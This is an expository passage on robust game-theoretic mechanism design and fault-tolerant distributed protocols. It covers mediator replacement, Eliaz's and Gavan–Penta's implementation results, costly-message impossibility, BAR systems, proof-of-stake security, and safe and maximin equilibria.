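All these numbers are for networks where messages arrive on time, so that silence shows something is wrong. On the Internet, a player who hasn't answered may be malicious or just have a slow connection. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2018) showed that more than 4(k + t) players can replace a mediator even when messages can be delayed. Geffner and Halpern (2021), in *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems*, proved that this limit can't be lowered in general.

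For k = t = 1 the number rises from seven to nine. Since two deviators may never say anything, the others must be able to finish after hearing from only seven of the nine. But the two silent players may be honest people with slow connections, in which case both deviators are among the seven. Seven is also the number that two deviators require when messages are punctual. (This count makes the limit plausible, but the proof is much harder.)

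The extra players don't fully make up for delay. Geffner and Halpern assume that one adversary controls both the deviators and the timing of messages, so it can choose which honest players to leave out. If nine people vote this way, two honest votes may go uncounted while two dishonest ones are included. In Geffner and Halpern's model, every message still arrives eventually, and its recipient knows who sent it.

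### Checking whether a robust plan exists

A conversation can replace a mediator only if the plan was already robust with the mediator. A mediator at the bargaining table could advise everyone to stay, but if one participant left, the others would still lose their whole payoff. Halpern notes that a (k,t)-robust equilibrium is not guaranteed to exist, except in the Nash case. A designer might therefore want a program that checks, from a system's description, whether the system has one.

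*Robust Equilibria in Mean-Payoff Games* (Brenguier, 2013) studies this for games that go on forever, where each player's payoff is a long-run average. One example is a server that sends files to two clients and stores their connections in a table with two slots. The programmer must choose where to store a new connection and when to serve the second slot. In three of the four possible combinations, a client who reconnects at the right moments can overwrite the other's entry or keep the first place in the queue. The most promising design stops one client from taking both slots and checks both slots in every cycle.

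Four designs are few enough to examine by hand, but if strategies may use both memory and chance, no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every game (it is *undecidable*). This is already true for three players and ordinary Nash equilibrium. If strategies may use memory but not chance, an algorithm exists, and the amount of computer memory it needs grows only as a power of the size of the game. But the problem is *PSPACE-complete*, meaning that it is among the hardest solvable with that much memory, so a fast general method is unlikely. For large systems, designers will usually have to prove that a particular design is robust, as engineers did for the aircraft computer, rather than have a program search for one.

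### A prize that one mistaken person can't misdirect

Designers who write the rules have more freedom because they can build a game around the result they want. In *implementation theory*, a planner has a rule that assigns the right outcome to each combination of people's preferences. The people know one another's preferences but the planner doesn't, so the planner must design a game whose equilibria lead to the right outcomes.

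Eliaz adds up to t faulty players, whom nobody can identify. (He writes k for this number.) In a *fault-tolerant equilibrium*, each player's action is a best choice whatever up to t others do, as long as the rest keep to the plan. Write M for the faulty players, a_M for what they do, a* for the planned actions and g for the outcome of the game. Then, for every player i, every set M of at most t others, and every a_M and aᵢ, player i must like

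g(a*ᵢ, a*_rest, a_M) at least as much as g(aᵢ, a*_rest, a_M).

This is Nash equilibrium when t = 0, and when t = n − 1 it means the planned action is best whatever anyone else does.

Eliaz requires the outcome to stay right, in addition to good incentives. Honest bidding in a second-price auction meets the incentive condition for every t. But one confused bidder who bids too much can win the item instead of the person who values it most, so the auction fails the outcome condition.

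One of Eliaz's simple mechanisms gives a single prize, such as an apartment, to the person who values it most. Everyone would like to have it. Those who don't get it would prefer it to go to the person who values it most, and would rather nobody got it than see it go to anyone else. Suppose there are five people, at most one of them is faulty, and Ann values the apartment most. Each person names a recipient and also writes down a list of people. The rules are:

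1. If at least four name the same person, that person gets the apartment.
2. If exactly three name the same person, that person still gets it, unless the other two agree on someone outside their pair. In that case their choice gets it.
3. Otherwise the planner keeps it. There is one exception, for the largest group of two or more who all name the same member of the group. That member gets the apartment if their list matches the group exactly and no other group is as large.

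The plan is for everyone to name Ann. If Ben names Dev by mistake, Ann still has four votes. Dev would like to exploit the mistake by also naming himself, but then he is in the pair that disagrees, and rule 2 ignores that pair. Cleo could get Dev the apartment by joining Ben, but she prefers Ann to have it. So nobody gains by deviating from the plan, whatever one faulty person does.

The mechanism must also discourage people from settling on the wrong recipient. Suppose everyone plans to name Ben. Cleo can't change the result alone, but if Dev might name Ann by mistake, Cleo would want to name Ann too, since together they could give Ann the apartment. Naming Ben is not always Cleo's best choice, so the plan is not a fault-tolerant equilibrium. Plans in which people disagree more widely are not equilibria either, because under Rule 3 somebody could gain by changing their list.

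However, "everyone names Ben" is still a Nash equilibrium, and people who are confident that nobody will make a mistake have no reason to leave it. Eliaz replies that to play such an equilibrium, people would have to know what others expect the faulty players to do, which is very hard to know. This doesn't prove that bad equilibria won't occur. A group that has gone years without an error may well expect none, and then the mechanism gives it no reason to leave a bad equilibrium.

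The example also shows where Eliaz's limit on faulty players comes from. Rule 2 compares a majority of n − t − 1 people with a minority of t + 1, and the majority must be larger:

n − t − 1 > t + 1, or t < n/2 − 1.

With four people, one of them faulty, each of the two groups would have two people, and the planner couldn't tell which group was which. One faulty player therefore requires five people, two require seven, and three require nine. The nine people needed for three faulty players are one fewer than Byzantine agreement requires without signatures, because everyone reports directly to a planner who counts honestly and knows who sent each report.

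Eliaz proves that, with at least three players and t below this limit, a planner can implement any rule that meets two conditions. Under *no veto power*, the rule must choose any outcome that at least n − 1 people consider best. The other condition, which Eliaz calls *k-monotonicity*, ensures that enough people can credibly object to a lie. It applies whenever the rule chooses an outcome c under one set of preferences but not under another. There must then be an outcome b and a group of at least t + 1 people who all like c at least as much as b under the first set, and at least one of them must prefer b under the second. The group needs at least t + 1 people so that it includes someone who isn't faulty. A rule that always chooses a dictator's favourite outcome fails this condition for any t above 0, since only one person's preferences count.

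### Settling for an acceptable outcome

A designer may not need the outcome to be exactly right after a mistake. In the auction where a spiteful rival raised the price, guaranteeing each bidder a minimum payoff was a more sensible goal than protecting a bargain. *Safe Implementation*, by Gavan and Penta, formalizes such guarantees. The designer specifies a rule f, which gives the best outcome f(θ) in each state of the world θ, and an *acceptability correspondence* A, which gives the set A(θ) of acceptable outcomes in that state. A mechanism is *safe* if all its Nash equilibria lead to f(θ) and up to t deviations from any of them lead to an outcome in A(θ).

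The difficulty is that the designer uses bad outcomes to keep people honest, and which bad outcomes are acceptable may depend on the very facts that people are lying about. Gavan and Penta illustrate this with three firms, each a monopolist in its own country. Firms 1 and 2 could operate anywhere, but firm 3 is deep in debt and can operate only at home. A competition authority can choose between three outcomes:

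- a: keep the three monopolies.
- b: open the markets to competition.
- c: let firm 3 go bankrupt, so that firms 1 and 2 split its market and its debt.

Demand in firm 3's market may be low, medium or high, and only the firms know which. The authority wants *a* when demand is low and *b* otherwise.

All three firms prefer a to b whether demand is low or high, so when it is high they would all like to say that it is low. To prevent this lie, the authority has to let some firm gain by contradicting the others. The only outcome a firm could prefer to a is c, because taking over part of firm 3's market is attractive when demand is high. But if demand really is low and a firm contradicts the others by mistake, firm 3 goes bankrupt under the same rule. Most of the firms consider this the worst outcome when demand is low, and the authority may then lack the political support to carry it out.

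If the authority declares c unacceptable when demand is low, it can no longer expose the lie. It then has to keep the monopolies when demand is high as well, so consumers get competition only when demand is medium. They lose competition when demand is high so that a single mistake can't bankrupt a firm when demand is low.

The general condition is called *comonotonicity*. For a rule that picks one outcome in each state, write Lᵢ(x, θ) for the outcomes that person i likes no more than x in state θ. Now compare two states, θ and θ′. If

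Lᵢ(f(θ), θ) ∩ A(θ) ⊆ Lᵢ(f(θ), θ′) for every person i,

then f(θ′) must equal f(θ), and everything in A(θ) must also be in A(θ′). The formula means that, among the outcomes acceptable in θ, none has overtaken f(θ) in anyone's ranking. In that case nobody has a reason to reveal that the state has changed. In the example, a and b are the only acceptable outcomes when demand is low, and everyone prefers a to b when demand is high too, so the rule must choose a in both states.

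The requirement that f stay the same is necessary for any safe mechanism, and the requirement on A is necessary when the acceptable sets are as small as a safe mechanism allows. With at least three people and t < n/2, comonotonicity is also sufficient if people's interests are opposed enough that no n − 1 of them ever agree on the best acceptable outcome. Protecting against one deviator then takes three people instead of Eliaz's five. The incentive guarantee is weaker, though, because a Nash equilibrium strategy may no longer be anyone's best choice once someone else deviates. Safe implementation does rule out every bad Nash equilibrium, including those in which everyone names Ben.

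The smaller the acceptable sets, the less the outcome can vary from state to state. Perfect safety would make f(θ) the only acceptable outcome in each state. There would then be no other acceptable outcome to compare it with, so the rule would have to choose the same outcome in every state. Near-perfect safety can be much less restrictive. Gavan and Penta study an economy with two goods in which people differ in how much of one good they would give up for the other. In that economy, a designer can implement almost any rule and keep the results of deviations as close to the ideal as desired. The prize can also be allocated safely if the acceptable outcomes always include leaving it unassigned and one other outcome besides the right one.

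Even modest guarantees can be impossible. Suppose three people must choose among three outcomes, and the designer wants to guarantee that nobody gets their worst one. If each person ranks a different outcome last, every choice gives someone their worst. No mechanism can provide this guarantee when people may have any preferences and there are at least as many people as outcomes.

### When the bound is wrong

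All these guarantees hold only if at most t participants deviate. Eliaz assumes that t is common knowledge, and compares the planner to an engineer who tells clients how many faults the system can take. If two people in the five-person prize mechanism are faulty and both name Dev, Dev gets the apartment, and two of Dev's friends could easily arrange this.

An attacker who can invent identities can exceed any fixed bound. Suppose 100 honest participants run an agreement protocol that requires n > 3t, and anyone may join. With 49 false accounts, the protocol still works because n is 149 and 3t is 147. With 50, it fails because both are 150. Signatures don't help, since each false account can sign its own messages. The designer needs some way to limit each person to one identity.

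Failures with a common cause can also exceed the bound. Suppose that each participant has an independent 1 percent chance of failing, and compare this with a case where there is also a 0.1 percent chance that a shared software bug makes them all fail. These are the chances that more than t fail:

| Participants (n) | Failures tolerated (t) | Independent failures only | With a shared bug as well |
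|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.06% | 0.16% |
| 7 | 2 | 0.003% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.0002% | 0.10% |

Without the bug, each step down the table makes the system more than ten times as safe, but with it, going from seven participants to ten adds almost no safety. A designer with ten machines would do better to run four independently written programs, each on at most three machines, so that a bug in any one program affects no more machines than the system can tolerate.

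## The objection that complete protection is impossible when acting has a cost

The thresholds for replacing a mediator with messages between players, such as the seven players needed to withstand one self-interested player and one unpredictable one, assume that messages are free. On real networks, messages use bandwidth and electricity. Wong and colleagues proved that any cost per message, however small, rules out (k,t)-robustness in a large class of useful systems, and adding players doesn't help.

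### A message to a dead computer

Their theorem is about *communication games*, which have these features:

- Sending a message costs the sender something and brings no immediate benefit. Receiving a message also has a cost.
- The participants benefit from some service, which they can provide only if at least two of them communicate.
- The service can keep working even if up to t participants fail.

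Wong and colleagues also assume that nobody can prove on their own that they sent a message. This assumption holds for most services in which computers store or pass on one another's files.

Let γ be the cost of a message. Suppose that some plan provides the service at least some of the time and is (k,t)-robust, with k and t both at least 1. The proof derives a contradiction:

1. The service requires communication, so somebody must send a first message. Say that x sends it to z with probability α, before x has received anything.
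2. Suppose z is dead from the start and never sends anything. Robustness has to cover this case, since t is at least 1.
3. Now let x follow the plan except for never sending anything to z. Because z is silent and x couldn't have proved that the message was sent, nobody else notices a difference. They all act as before, and x gets the same service.
4. On average, x saves at least αγ, so x gains by breaking the plan.
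5. But (k,t)-robustness requires that nobody can gain by deviating, whatever up to t others do.

The argument leaves open a plan in which nobody ever sends a message, but that plan provides no service.

When x sends the message, x doesn't know that z is dead. The saving is visible only in hindsight, but (k,t)-robustness requires choices that nobody regrets even in hindsight. Wong and colleagues compare this to deciding whether to insure a car against theft, where no decision is best in every case. The premium is wasted if nobody steals the car, but not paying it is a mistake if somebody does. Buying insurance would also be a mistake if an eccentric millionaire turned up and gave $1,000,000 to anybody without it.

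*A Theory of BAR Games*, by Clement, Napper and colleagues, presents an earlier version of the theorem, along with evidence that the cost of messages causes the impossibility. It examines a standard protocol by Dolev and Strong, in which one computer broadcasts a value and the others forward it until all the healthy ones agree. The protocol is (k,t)-robust if messages are free, but not if they have any cost.

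### Knowing who is faulty, or how

Even if everyone knows exactly who is faulty, but not what the faulty participants will do, the same proof shows that a robust plan can never have a healthy participant send a message to a faulty one. Shunning the faulty participants also fails if one of them might reward a message with something worth more than γ, because anyone who shunned it would regret missing the reward.

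Suppose everyone knows how the faulty participants will behave, but not who they are. If the faulty ones are dead from the start, the original proof applies unchanged. If they act normally until some known moment and then go silent, nobody wants to be the first to send a message after that moment, since the recipient may be dead. All the messages must therefore come earlier. But the sender of the last message loses no later cooperation by staying silent, so that message isn't worth sending either, and the same reasoning rules out each message before it. The same thing happens if the faulty participants start flooding everyone with messages at a known moment.

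These proofs don't cover faulty participants who keep reacting to how others treat them. This exception is small, since crashes are among the most common faults and crashed participants stop reacting.

### Regret is not harm

The proof shows that x could have done better, but not that z's failure made x worse off. Under the plan, the message lowers x's payoff whether or not z has failed.

An example based on Wong and colleagues' *quorum game* illustrates the difference. Ann, Ben, Cleo and Dev each run one computer in a shared service. In every round, each may send one message to each of the others. Anyone who hears from at least two others gets a service worth 100 that round, and each message costs 1 to send and 1 to receive. They all follow the same rule: send to everyone, but stop sending to anyone who has ever failed to send to you, and stop sending altogether once two people have failed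 to send to you.

If all the computers work, each person pays for six messages and gets 94 per round. If Dev's computer is dead from the start, Ann sends three messages and receives two in the first round, which leaves her with 95. She then stops sending to Dev and gets 96 per round. She would have done better not to send Dev the first message, but she is still slightly better off than if Dev's computer had worked. Whatever Dev's computer does, each of the others still hears from two people and never pays for more than six messages, so none of them gets less than 94. The rule is therefore 1-immune, even though it can't be (1,1)-robust under the theorem.

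So the theorem doesn't refute protection from harm. It refutes the stronger demand that following the rules be everyone's best choice whatever the deviators do. (Costly messages can also threaten immunity, but for a different reason. If Dev could send Ann a thousand messages in a round, receiving them would cost her far more than the service is worth. The limit of one message per round prevents this, and a real system would need some similar limit.)

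The stronger demand still matters, because immunity protects people only while enough of the others follow the plan. Clement and colleagues show what can happen otherwise in the Dolev–Strong protocol. Suppose there are ten computers and up to two of them are faulty. A computer that receives the value from the original sender is supposed to forward it to the other eight, but a lazy one could forward it to only two. At least one of those two or the sender is healthy and will send the value to everyone, so one lazy computer saves bandwidth and does no harm. If they are all lazy, though, the value may not reach everyone, and the faulty computers can make the healthy ones disagree every time.

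### Replies that accept some regret

Wong and colleagues propose replacing "regret-free" solution concepts with "regret-brave" ones, under which people make sensible choices based on what they expect, accepting that they may regret those choices later.

In the four-person service, the third partner works like an insurance policy. Ann needs messages from only two people, and each partner costs her 2 per round, 1 for sending and 1 for receiving. She could drop Dev, who would then stop sending to her as well. If at most one of the other computers fails, her payoff per round, once everyone has adjusted, is as follows:

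| | Nobody fails | Dev's computer fails | Ben's or Cleo's computer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann keeps all three partners | 94 | 96 | 96 |
| Ann drops Dev | 96 | 96 | 0 |

If Ann were sure that nobody would fail, she would drop Dev and save 2 per round. But if she prepares for the worst, she keeps all three partners, because her worst case is then 94 instead of 0. In a *t-maximin equilibrium*, no player can improve their worst case by deviating, where the worst case covers any t faulty players and anything they might do. Wong and colleagues prove that the rule is such an equilibrium if the service is worth enough compared with the messages, which in this example means more than eight messages.

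Under this rule, if two computers each miss a single round and then recover, all the computers end up not sending to each other, and the service never resumes. The guarantee covers only one faulty computer, so it doesn't apply here, but the result resembles the jammed dials in the prison.

Ann could instead estimate how likely each fault is and choose what is best on average. If everyone does this, and nobody can do better given their beliefs, the result is a *Bayes equilibrium*. Suppose Ann values each round's payoff 10 percent less than the previous round's. Keeping all her partners is then worth at least 94/0.1 = 940 in total. Dropping Dev is worth less than this only if the chance that Ben's or Cleo's computer fails is more than about 0.2 percent per round. If she thinks their computers are more reliable than that, she will drop Dev instead of following the rule.

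Neither approach restricts what faulty participants can do. The assumptions concern how self-interested participants make decisions, so a wrong belief affects whether they follow the plan, not how well the plan works if they do. Still, Abraham and colleagues warn in their 2011 review that if faulty participants do something unexpected, a self-interested participant's strategy may be "painfully far from a best response".

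Another option is to settle for an approximate equilibrium. Ann would gain only about 2 percent by dropping Dev. Abraham and colleagues find it reasonable to ignore such gains, since deviating usually means writing a new protocol or installing altered software, which may be buggy or malicious. This argument is good when everyone has to do the work alone, but weaker when one person can write the altered program and thousands can download it, as happened with Kazaa Lite, an unofficial version of the file-sharing program Kazaa. Tolerating small gains also doesn't address the case of the eccentric millionaire.

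### Backup and streaming services

Engineers have built working systems on these weaker assumptions. Aiyer and colleagues designed BAR-Backup, a shared backup service whose members store encrypted pieces of one another's files. They assume that self-interested members expect faulty members to harm them as much as possible. They also assume that self-interested members value their backups too much to take any additional risk of losing them just to avoid sending a message.

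BAR-Backup has two ways of dealing with members who stay silent, even though outsiders can't easily verify a complaint about them. At the lowest level, each member ignores anyone who owes them a message until it arrives. For storage requests, the whole group acts as a witness. If Ann sends Dev a request through the group and he doesn't answer in time, everyone knows that he is at fault, and the group can expel him. Sending every file through the group would be slow, so Ann normally deals with Dev directly and involves the group only if he doesn't answer. For a 2 MB file, this shortcut cut traffic to a fifth and time by 40 percent.

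In tests with 11 computers, a member could store 100 MB in 219 seconds and retrieve it in 90. Recovering it after a disk failure took just under six minutes. The data would have survived the loss of three of the ten computers that stored it. A joint decision took up to 60 milliseconds with five computers and 175 with 23. An earlier protocol that didn't account for selfishness took 15 milliseconds, even on slower machines. Aiyer and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their use of digital signatures. Their system is still fast enough for a backup service, which rarely needs an answer within a fraction of a second.

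The practical restrictions are more serious than the delay:

- A trusted authority decides who may join.
- Members who collude count as faulty.
- Withstanding f faulty members takes 3f + 2 members instead of the usual 3f + 1. A slow member might try to obstruct the others when they move on without its proposal, so the protocol excludes that member from the step and needs one more to replace it.
- A message reporting that nothing arrived has to be as long as the longest real message, so that nobody can save bandwidth by lying.
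- Members who are late must send extra messages as a "penance".
- Groups of more than a few dozen members would have to split up, and Aiyer and colleagues left the communication between the parts for later work.

BAR Gossip, a system for streaming live data, has similar drawbacks. According to Abraham and colleagues, such systems can't let members come and go, adapt poorly to changing conditions, and make members send garbage data to keep bandwidth use balanced. This waste is needed to ensure that nobody gains anything at all by cheating.

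FlightPath, a later streaming system, relaxes that requirement and lets a member gain up to a tenth by deviating. Abraham and colleagues report that it streams with almost no interruptions, allows members to join and leave, and limits uploads so that people with ordinary home connections can take part. A gain of a tenth is hardly worth altering the software for someone watching a video, but a company with thousands of machines might well pay a programmer to get it.

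### Blockchains and bribes

People may have much more to gain by cheating on a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers maintain together. In a *proof-of-stake* system, participants called validators put down a deposit, or stake, and vote on each new block of transactions. A block is accepted when a *quorum*, usually just over two thirds of the validators, has signed it. Validators who sign two conflicting blocks can lose their deposits, but they may also be able to spend the same coins twice, once in each version of the record.

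*CoBRA* (Avarikioti, Kokoris Kogias and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary quorum-based protocols can't be secure once Byzantine and self-interested validators together make up a third of the total, if messages may be late for an unknown length of time. Suppose there are 100 validators and a quorum is 67. If 34 of them collude, they can show one block to half of the 66 honest validators and a conflicting block to the other half. Each block then gets 33 honest signatures and 34 dishonest ones, which makes a quorum. Deposits don't solve the problem, because a cheater can pass for the victim of a slow network until it is too late to take the deposit.

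If every message arrives within a known time, the others can discover the cheating before the deposits are gone, and the limit rises to two thirds. At that point, the colluders can form a quorum without any honest validators. (Both limits apply where customers accept a signed certificate without making further enquiries.)

Avarikioti and colleagues' own protocol reaches the higher limit. It withstands up to a third of validators being Byzantine and another third being self-interested, if messages arrive within a known time. The protocol caps the value of transactions that can become final before cheating is detected, so that no self-interested validator can gain more than their deposit. It lifts the cap when more than about five sixths of validators sign a record, because two conflicting records can't both have that much support. Of a million blocks on the Cosmos network, over 99 percent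 met this threshold. The longest run of blocks that didn't meet it lasted about 15 minutes. On average, about $180,000 would change hands in that time, which is less than the smallest deposit of any active validator, about $470,000.

On a blockchain, a real counterpart to the eccentric millionaire is someone who may offer a validator a bribe to hold back a transaction. If the bribe is larger than the fee for including the transaction, the validator does better by taking the bribe. For this reason, Avarikioti and colleagues call it "unattainable" to make following the protocol the best choice against every adversary. They require only that no validator can profit by helping to create conflicting records or to block a transaction forever. A bribe may still delay a transaction, but not indefinitely, because the briber eventually runs out of coins and can earn more only in periods when at least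 one honest validator also gets a block accepted.

This solution depends on the assumptions that Byzantine validators have no spare coins at the start and that self-interested validators ignore any promise the blockchain itself can't enforce. The guarantee wouldn't cover a rich attacker who paid validators in cash and whom they trusted. The model also treats the cost of running a validator as negligible compared with the rewards, so it largely leaves out the kind of cost that Wong and colleagues' theorem depends on.

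### Larger quorums and larger coalitions

*SNARE* raises the limits by requiring more signatures. With 101 validators, it requires a quorum of 81. Any two groups of 81 must share at least 61 members, and an honest validator never signs two conflicting decisions. A coalition of 60 therefore can't produce a conflict, whatever its members want and however much they could steal. This protects against coalitions of about 60 percent without deposits, but adds one round of messages. The result is consistent with the limit of one third, which applies to smaller quorums.

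However, no more than 20 of the 101 validators may be fully Byzantine. The other members of the coalition may lie, but they have to keep taking part, because if 21 validators go silent, the remaining 80 are too few for a quorum. This is the always/never dilemma again, since a larger quorum makes a false decision harder to reach but a true one easier to block. *SNARE* can be (k,t)-robust despite the theorem because it also assumes that messages cost practically nothing.

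Beyond 60 percent, the protocol relies on baiting. Suppose that 20 Byzantine and 45 self-interested validators try to spend $10 million twice. If the 45 share the loot, each gets about $222,000. Three of them would have to betray the plan to stop it. One betrayer, chosen at random, receives a reward worth 60 deposits, and the other two lose their own. On average, each betrayer gets

(60 − 2)/3 ≈ 19.3 deposits.

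With a deposit of about $11,500, this comes to $222,000, so a slightly larger deposit makes betrayal the better choice. By the same method, *SNARE* can withstand coalitions of up to about 73 percent with deposits of around $48,000, less than 0.5 percent of the $10 million.

But betrayal is the better choice only for a member who expects two others to betray as well, since one betrayer can't stop the theft. Members who trust one another may never expect that. *SNARE* also adapts an earlier protocol called TRAP, which Avarikioti and colleagues criticize for covering only a single decision when cheaters on a blockchain can strike repeatedly. *SNARE* sets its deposits according to what a coalition could gain from one block, so the same objection seems to apply to it above 60 percent.

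Naderi and Gramoli (2026), in *STAKE*, address repeated decisions. Their protocol needs only slightly more than a third of the participants to be honest, even if messages may be delayed for an unknown time. Fewer than a third may be Byzantine, and the rest may be self-interested. This is compatible with the impossibility result of Avarikioti and colleagues, which counts a protocol as broken if a profitable attack is possible even once. Naderi and Gramoli require only that attacks be unprofitable on average.

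To spend coins twice, the attackers have to cut part of the network off from the rest. If they succeed with probability p and can use the proceeds for bribes, each participant's deposit must be more than p² times the coins that participant is free to spend. Somebody with $1,000 to spend needs a deposit of just over $10 when p is 0.1, and just over a tenth of a cent when p is 0.001.

Naderi and Gramoli argue that p is low, partly because they know of no successful double spending on Bitcoin since 2013. But the required deposit is very sensitive to p. If a designer assumes p is 0.001 and it is actually 0.1, the deposits are 10,000 times too small.

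## Planning for the worst case or for the likely case

Naderi and Gramoli keep deposits small because they assume attacks rarely succeed. A designer who plans for the worst case doesn't need this assumption, but may have to give up a lot. Halpern's bargaining example is simple enough to show how much, since a player who stays gets 2 only if everyone stays, while a player who goes home always gets 1.

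### When people leave the table by mistake

Suppose everyone plans to stay, but each person independently has a 1 percent chance of going home by mistake. A player who follows maximin compares the worst result of each choice, which is 0 for staying and 1 for going home. This player therefore goes home, whether there are two people at the table or a thousand.

A player who maximises the average payoff has to know how many people there are. With n people, the chance that all the others stay is 0.99ⁿ⁻¹, so staying is worth on average

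2 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹.

Staying is worth 1.01 with 69 people and just under 1 with 70, so this player stays at tables of up to 69 and leaves larger ones. At a table of ten, staying is worth 1.83, and the maximin player gives up nearly half of that to avoid a 9 percent risk. At a table of 100, staying is worth only 0.74, and both players go home.

The limit of 69 depends on the error rate and on the size of the loss. Let ε be the error rate, and suppose that anyone who stays when somebody else has left loses L instead of getting 0. Staying is then better on average when

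(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹ > (1 + L)/(2 + L).

The largest table at which it is worth staying comes out as follows:

| Payoff for staying when somebody has left | Error rate 0.1% | Error rate 1% | Error rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 693 | 69 | 7 |
| −5 | 155 | 16 | 2 |
| −50 | 20 | 2 | None |
| −500 | 2 | None | None |

With a loss of 500, a player who maximizes the average payoff behaves almost exactly like a maximin player. The two rules differ most when mistakes are rare and the loss is moderate.

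It also matters whether the mistakes are independent. If the only mistake is a false fire alarm that sends all the others home together 1 percent of the time, staying is worth 1.98 at a table of any size. One departure does as much damage as several, so it is better if the departures coincide. Common causes are bad for backup systems, however, because those work as long as one part survives.

### Between Nash equilibrium and maximin

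Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, builds the chance of irrational behaviour into the definition of an equilibrium. In the two-player version, player i is hostile with probability εᵢ and sensible otherwise, so the player's whole strategy is a mixture:

σᵢ = εᵢτᵢ + (1 − εᵢ)ρᵢ.

The sensible part, ρᵢ, is a best response to the other player's whole strategy, including its hostile part. The hostile part, τᵢ, is whatever hurts the other player most. If both players' strategies have this form, they are an *ε-safe equilibrium*. If both players have zero probability of being hostile, this is a Nash equilibrium. A player who is never hostile plays a maximin strategy against an opponent who always is.

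Ganzfried uses hostility as a cautious stand-in for arbitrary behaviour, and doesn't assume that irrational opponents are stupid or crazy. They may value the outcomes differently or have worked out a different equilibrium. In Selten's trembling-hand equilibrium, players make every possible mistake with a vanishingly small probability. In a safe equilibrium, the mistakes are as harmful as possible, and the player chooses what probability to assign to them. With more than two players, Ganzfried takes one player's point of view and assumes that each of the others may be hostile to that player. The most hostile act at the bargaining table is to go home, so if each of the others has a 0.01 probability of being hostile, "everyone means to stay" is a safe equilibrium for up to 69 people.

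A safe equilibrium always exists. The proof splits each of the two players into a sensible half and a hostile half, creating a four-player game. That game has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem, and rejoining the halves gives a safe equilibrium of the original game.

Finding a safe equilibrium is *PPAD-hard*, meaning at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, and nobody knows a fast general method for that. To prove it, Ganzfried gives each player an extra action that leaves everyone with less than the worst payoff in the original game. The hostile halves always choose it and the sensible halves never do, so the sensible halves end up playing a Nash equilibrium of the original game. A fast method for finding safe equilibria would therefore also find Nash equilibria quickly. In tests on random games, an exact algorithm took less than a second on average for two players with 20 options each,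 but almost eight minutes for three players with five options each.

Ganzfried's first example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends:

| Own choice | The other swerves | The other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0 | −1 |
| Go straight | 1 | −10 |

The maximin strategy is to swerve, which never yields less than −1. If the other driver goes straight with probability q, swerving yields −q on average and going straight yields 1 − 11q. The two averages are equal when q = 0.1, so there is a Nash equilibrium in which each driver swerves 90 percent of the time.

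Now suppose that the other driver is hostile with probability ε, and so goes straight whatever happens. If ε is 0.05, a sensible opponent can go straight about 5 percent of the time, making the total chance that the other driver goes straight about 10 percent, and the first driver can still play the Nash strategy. Once ε exceeds 0.1, going straight has a lower expected payoff than swerving, even if every sensible opponent swerves. The first driver therefore always swerves, as maximin requires. But sensible opponents can work this out, so they all go straight, and the first driver gets −1 every time instead of −0.1 on average.

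The change from Nash to maximin can also pass through something in between. In Ganzfried's second example, a guard protects one of three targets, and the attacker picks one to attack. The last column, worked out from Ganzfried's payoffs, gives the guard's average payoff if the attacker does as much damage as possible:

| Chance that the attacker is hostile | How often the guard protects targets 1, 2 and 3 | Guard's payoff in the worst case |
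|---|---|---|
| Up to 31% (Nash) | 31%, 47%, 22% | −3.06 |
| 31% to 57% | 44%, 37%, 19% | −1.77 |
| Above 57% (maximin) | 61%, 1%, 37% | −0.96 |

The guard's payoff in the Nash equilibrium of this game is also −0.96. The guard can therefore choose maximin from the start without losing anything, whereas the Nash strategy risks a payoff of −3.06 for no additional gain.

### Caution that costs nothing

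Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, challenge the common view that people who always expect the worst must do worse than people who play a Nash equilibrium. One of their counterexamples has three options, and the players don't randomise:

| Own choice | The other picks x | The other picks y | The other picks z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 2 | 7 |
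| y | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| z | 8 | 4 | 6 |

The worst payoffs from x, y and z are 1, 3 and 4, so a maximin player picks z. Two maximin players get 6 each, while the only Nash equilibrium, in which both pick y, gives them 5 each. A player who knows that the other will pick z can get 7 by switching to x, but this also raises the maximin player's payoff from 6 to 8.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that two maximin players can both do better than in every Nash equilibrium, and that this result can survive small changes in the payoffs, as long as one player has at least three options and the other at least two. It can't happen when each player has only two options, which rules out bargaining games of that size. Across all symmetric three-option games of the kind shown here, neither rule is better on balance.

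Maximin is also easier to use. Players need to know only their own payoffs, and in a two-player game a computer can find the strategy quickly. They don't have to agree on an equilibrium either. When a game has two Nash equilibria, players who each aim for a different one may get less than maximin would have guaranteed them.

### When the worst case should decide

At a table of 100 people, with a payoff of 0 for those left behind, staying is better on average if the error rate is below about 0.7 percent. A player who knows only that the rate is between 0.1 and 1 percent can't tell whether to stay. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) argues that such uncertainty is real and that regulators face it in areas that may include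 artificial intelligence.

One traditional answer is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely. Sunstein calls this arbitrary, and the table shows why. The value of staying depends on how the possibilities are divided. If "everyone else stays" and "somebody leaves" are equally likely, staying is worth exactly 1, the same as leaving. If each person is equally likely to stay or leave, staying is worth practically nothing.

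Sometimes a rough range is enough to make a decision. Sunstein gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion, which is worth having even at the low end. Similarly, a player who knows only that the error rate is at most 1 percent can safely stay at a table of 50.

Where no such range is available, the philosopher John Rawls defended maximin under three conditions: the probabilities are unknown, the chooser cares little about gaining more than the guaranteed minimum, and the alternatives could end in something unacceptable. Sunstein applies these conditions to regulation, and the philosopher Stephen Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. A second key for a nuclear weapon meets these conditions fairly well, at least for a first strike, where delay does little harm. The bargaining table doesn't meet them, because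 staying could double a player's payoff and the worst result is only 0.

Irreversible losses are another reason for caution, because averages can hide them. Suppose a gamble doubles a person's wealth 90 percent of the time and otherwise wipes it out. Someone who stakes everything on it ten times in a row ends up with about 357 times their original wealth on average, but has a 65 percent chance of ending up with nothing. This doesn't by itself justify maximin, because a person who dreads poverty can give ruin a very low payoff and then maximise the average, as in the bottom rows of the table of error rates. That payoff needs to account for everything the loss would rule out afterwards.

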